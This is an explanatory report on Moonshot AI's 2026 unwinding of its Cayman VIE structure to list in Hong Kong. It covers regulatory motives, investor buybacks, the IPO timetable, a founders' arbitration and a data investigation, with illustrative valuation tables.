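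China restricts foreign ownership of internet and telecoms businesses. Chinese start-ups that wanted dollars from foreign venture funds got round the restriction with a chain of companies. A foreign investor buys shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which sets up a subsidiary in mainland China. The subsidiary signs contracts with a separate mainland company that has the licences and runs the business. The investor owns no part of that company but has a claim on it through the contracts, under which the company hands over its profits, usually as service fees, and its registered owners promise to vote as instructed.

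The mainland company at the end of this chain is the variable interest entity, or VIE. "Red-chip structure" is a broader term for any arrangement in which a company registered outside mainland China holds a mainland business, through either contracts or share ownership. Moonshot's structure fits both descriptions, so reports that it was dismantling its "red-chip structure" or its "VIE" refer to the same thing.

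Official ownership records can be misleading for a company with this structure. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) reported in April that Yang Zhilin held 78.968% of Moonshot's mainland company. His economic stake in Moonshot was smaller, because Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan and others had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side, where their stakes did not appear on the mainland register.

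The structure's weakness is that it depends entirely on the contracts. If the mainland owners broke them and a Chinese court refused to enforce them, the foreign investors would own a Cayman company with very little in it. Investors have accepted this risk for decades. Alibaba and Tencent are listed through offshore companies that use VIEs, and China has never formally banned the arrangement.

### Why regulators turned against it

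Chinese companies need clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission to list overseas. Under the commission's revised rules, a company with a VIE must justify keeping it, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, and the commission prefers applicants based on the mainland.

The regulator cleared Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou company with a VIE, on 12 February, then approved no other company with a VIE for more than two months. No new applications from such companies appeared either. Caixin reported that by 17 April, companies with VIEs had made only 28 of the 470 listing filings under the current system, about 6%. The halt is better evidence than that share, which proves little because many companies never needed a VIE.

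The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO* says the restrictions aim to prevent capital outflows. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) mentions stronger oversight and simpler compliance. An offshore holding company makes both harder because it can raise money abroad and keep it there, and its shareholders can sell the whole business to a foreign buyer without transferring any shares in the mainland company.

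The sale of Manus to Meta made that last possibility concrete. Manus, which makes an AI agent, had Chinese founders and had moved to Singapore before the sale. The week the Chinese government ordered the acquisition undone, The Information reported that the securities regulator had signalled it was less likely to approve listings by Chinese companies incorporated abroad. Moonshot and DeepRoute.ai, another Chinese start-up, were considering incorporating in China instead.

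The order alone cannot have started the shift. The gap in approvals began in February, and Ben's Bites' *Moonshot AI may scrap its Cayman structure* links to a March Wall Street Journal report that Moonshot might replace its Cayman company with a mainland or Hong Kong one. But the controversy over Manus also began before the order, and it may have hardened a policy that was already forming.

Moonshot first asked for an exemption. It had some reason to hope for one, because MiniMax had listed in January through a Cayman company with a VIE. Unwinding would also be slow. Caixin estimated that a full unwinding would take six to 12 months, plus regulatory reviews, and the law firm King & Wood Mallesons was advising AI companies not to rush.

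By May the chances of an exemption looked poor. Chinese rules on data security, algorithms and the registration of AI models left it unclear how much of a company like Moonshot foreigners could own. On 3 April a competitor, StepFun, had converted its Shanghai company into a form suitable for a direct listing. StepFun had state-linked shareholders, and regulators were questioning why a company with so much domestic capital needed an offshore structure. Moonshot was becoming open to the same question, since Yicai Global reported on 19 May that Moonshot's shareholders included state-owned investors. Waiting for an exemption that would probably be refused could have delayed Moonshot by months.

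### The unwinding from May to November

Moonshot told its shareholders by e-mail in the week of 18 May that it would begin dismantling the structure, Bloomberg Law reported. It hoped to finish by the end of July, before the second round opened. That left about ten weeks for work that normally takes at least six months.

Moonshot reportedly completed one important step on time when it converted its mainland company into a joint stock company on 29 July. A mainland company needs this legal form to sell shares to the public, and the shares it lists in Hong Kong are called H-shares. The conversion prepared the mainland company to list, but Moonshot still had to deal with the Cayman company and its shareholders.

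On 8 August, 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, relayed a Financial Times report that Moonshot might need to resolve the position of its offshore fundraising company before it could list. The Information wrote in early September that Moonshot "went through an overhaul", but a week later 杨 cited a South China Morning Post source who said the VIE had not yet been fully dismantled.

According to Sacra's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was deactivating the Cayman company and transferring investors' stakes to its main Chinese operating company. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) reports that Moonshot would buy back the early investors' offshore shares, and the investors would put the money into the mainland company.

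By mid-November, Moonshot had therefore missed its own July deadline by more than three months. Only six months had passed since the notice to shareholders, though, which is not slow by ordinary standards. The July target looks optimistic, perhaps because Moonshot wanted to reassure investors who were about to pay for shares. As of early December, there was no confirmation that the Cayman company had closed.

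### What happens to the dollar investors

Suppose a foreign fund paid $20 million for shares that now represent 2% of Moonshot. At the July valuation of $35 billion, those shares are worth $700 million. The Cayman company could buy them back for the original $20 million, and the fund could then invest that money in the mainland company for a 2% stake. The $20 million would return to Moonshot, and the fund's stake would be unchanged.

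If the Cayman company instead paid the current value, it would need $700 million for this one fund. The fund might owe tax on a $680 million gain, even though it would still own 2% of Moonshot and have no cash left over. Moonshot could not have bought out all its early investors this way at once. If they held 30% of the company, for instance, their shares would have been worth $10.5 billion. The money Moonshot had at the end of 2025 plus what it raised by July came to roughly $7.6 billion. The buyback price was probably much lower, or the money moved in stages. Neither 钛媒体 nor Sacra gives a price.

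Moonshot also could not simply copy the early investors' contractual rights from a Cayman company to a Chinese one. Caixin lists exit terms, redemption rights and options among the matters to renegotiate. A redemption right typically lets an investor demand its money back if the company fails to list by a certain date. Investors who had accepted different terms at different prices would all have to agree to the new arrangement, and any with a veto could hold out for a better deal.

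CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot planned a joint venture structure that would let its dollar funds keep their investments. Such a joint venture is a mainland company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders. In November, 钛媒体 added that investors might still be able to make dollar transactions through an entity outside the mainland. This partly answers The Next Web's question in May about whether Moonshot would have to rewrite its dollar rounds in renminbi.

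The change would give a foreign fund a stake in the actual business, so it would no longer depend on the VIE contracts. But its shares would come under Chinese company law, which bars holders of shares issued before a public offering from selling them for a year after the listing. If Moonshot lists as a mainland company, its private investors will therefore almost certainly have to wait a year to sell, whatever they negotiated. Their existing shares would also need regulatory clearance to become H-shares before they could trade in Hong Kong.

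### Why the change mattered to a round raised inside China

A mainland fund has the opposite problem from a foreign one, because buying shares in a Cayman company means moving money out of China, which requires approval for outbound investment. State-owned funds must also follow special procedures for handling public assets, a difficulty Caixin described in StepFun's case. If a mainland fund can buy shares in the mainland company instead, it can pay in yuan and appear on the Chinese register.

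The restructuring became more important once China reportedly told Moonshot to refuse American money unless it had explicit approval. Mainland investors were the obvious replacement, and they could buy into a mainland company much more easily. These investors could also help with the listing. According to the Financial Times report that 杨 relayed, the restructuring and the arrival of state-backed investors were parts of the same effort to win regulatory approval.

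Anyone who invested in July or August took a risk, because some offshore investors had not yet moved to the mainland company. A new investor's percentage depends on how many mainland shares the older investors eventually receive. For example, if the company has 1,000 million shares once everyone has moved, a new investor who buys 10 million of them owns 1%. If the early investors negotiate an extra 20 million shares for agreeing to the change, that stake falls to 0.98%. A well-drafted agreement would prevent this small loss. A failed restructuring would be much worse, since it could leave the investor in a company that still couldn't list.

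### The listing timetable

Bloomberg's *Moonshot Is Said to Consider Hong Kong IPO as AI Stocks Flourish* reported in March that Moonshot was in the early stages of considering a listing. In July the company sent shareholders a resolution to approve one. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had told investors the IPO could come within six months.

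TechNode attributed the denial of an August application to an unnamed insider, but 香港商報's *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026) attributed it to Moonshot itself. The denial was correct, but DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026) reports that Moonshot applied on 2 September and declined to comment. The Chinese outlet LatePost broke the news that day.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) identifies the document as an A1, the exchange's listing application. Because Moonshot filed it confidentially, the exchange can question the company about its accounts and ownership before the public sees either. This may also explain how Moonshot could apply with the Cayman company still open. The exchange could review the application while Moonshot unwound the Cayman structure, provided the ownership was settled before the listing.

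| Date of report (2026) | Expected listing | Expected proceeds | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | As soon as within six months | Not given | Stanciuc |
| 8 August | End of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 | Not given | 杨 |
| 3 September | Subject to regulatory approval | $3 billion | China Money Network |
| 4 September | This year | Up to $5 billion | 金融界 |
| 10 September | First quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Not given | 杨 |
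| 7 October | First quarter of 2027 | Up to $5 billion | Kitson; Al Bayan |

The move from "this year" to early 2027 was a fairly short delay. Six months from the July report ended in mid-January, so a listing at the end of March would be about ten weeks later. In August, two people told the Financial Times that the listing might have to wait until the following year, while a third thought it could come sooner if Moonshot resolved its regulatory problems.

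It is also unclear whether the expected proceeds increased. The $3 billion and $5 billion figures came out a day apart, and the second was a maximum, so they may be two sources' descriptions of the same undecided plan. At a valuation of $50 billion before the new money, Moonshot would sell 5.7% of the company to raise $3 billion or 9.1% to raise $5 billion.

金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) names Bank of America as overall coordinator, the bank mainly responsible for organising the sale. Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and the Chinese investment bank CICC were also involved. Kitson wrote in October that Moonshot could start sounding out investors that month. These talks give a company an early idea of the price it can get, but nobody has reported what the investors thought.

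On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai, on the technology-focused STAR Market. One source, quoted in 杨's summary, said the company had raised the idea with investors after discussing a Hong Kong listing in July. Another said talks about a Shanghai listing could start soon. Possible motives were weak prices for AI shares in Hong Kong and the crowded queue to list there.

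A denial appeared the same evening. DoNews's headline attributed it to Moonshot, but the text cites an unnamed person who told a Chinese newspaper that the report was untrue. The item, which is labeled as AI-generated, adds that Moonshot had not recently been preparing for a public offering. That is hard to believe, because the company had applied for one eight days earlier. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as a plan, since the original report described only a possibility. The restructuring does make a Shanghai listing more practical, because a mainland joint stock company can sell shares in both Shanghai and Hong Kong.

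### A founders' dispute and a data investigation

A legal claim against Moonshot's founders could complicate the listing. Yang and Zhang Yutao, now Moonshot's chief technology officer, founded the software company Recurrent.ai in 2016. Recurrent and some of its investors accuse them of setting up Moonshot without permission from Recurrent's board and enriching themselves at Recurrent's expense, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). The case has been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024. In October the two sides were discussing a settlement.

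Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares when the company began. It and its investors now want compensation equal to another 10.5% of those shares, or about 2.3% of the company today, because later rounds have diluted the original shares. One person valued the claim at more than $700 million, based on the $30 billion valuation discussed in June. At the second round's price, it would be worth more than $1 billion.

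Yang has denied wrongdoing and said he had an agreement with Recurrent's board. His lawyer called the case baseless in 2024. Recurrent's lawyers also allege that servers containing important data went to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission in April 2023. Their letter gave no evidence, and Reuters could not verify its claims.

Other shareholders' stakes would not shrink if Yang and Zhang settled with their own shares, and would shrink by only about a fortieth if Moonshot issued new ones. The uncertainty about ownership is more awkward, because a company seeking a listing has to explain who owns it and whether anyone disputes that. One of Reuters' sources did not expect the case to jeopardise the IPO but thought it could raise governance, ownership and disclosure questions.

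The data investigation is harder to assess. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information on 22 September that China's internet regulator was investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek over data that may have reached Anthropic. A company that trains on another model's answers must send it questions, which could contain users' information or the company's own code. Moonshot thus faced questions in both countries about what may have been the same conduct, with the Americans objecting to what it had allegedly taken from Claude and the Chinese regulator concerned about the data it might have sent.

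This makes Moonshot's prospectus difficult to draft, because an explanation that satisfies the Chinese regulator could give its American accusers evidence. The investigation could still end with nothing worse than an order to tighten procedures. As of early December, no outcome was known, and there was no sign that the investigation had delayed the application.

### What a delay or a low price would cost

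The table extends the earlier break-even example to a wider range of listing prices, using the same invented 1,040 million shares. The valuations exclude money raised in the IPO.

| Valuation at the IPO | Price per share | First-round investors | Second-round investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $28.85 | Down 18% | Down 42% |
| $40 billion | $38.46 | Up 10% | Down 23% |
| $52 billion | $50.00 | Up 43% | Break even |
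| $70 billion | $67.31 | Up 92% | Up 35% |

A delay raises the price both groups need. Suppose they want to earn 20% a year, Moonshot lists at the end of March 2027, and they can sell a year later. Investors who paid at the end of July 2026 would need Moonshot's existing shares to be worth about $49 billion by then, and those who paid a month later would need about $69 billion. If the listing slipped by another six months, they would need $54 billion and $76 billion. They can't lock in the IPO price, so a successful first day would help them only if the shares held their value for the following year.

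A low offer could also divide the two groups of investors. Hong Kong generally requires private investors' special rights, such as the right to be repaid first, to end by the time a company lists. At a $40 billion valuation, first-round investors could accept the offer and still have a paper gain. Second-round investors would give up any protection they had for shares worth less than they paid, so they might prefer to wait. Whether they could block the listing depends on voting rights that nobody has disclosed.
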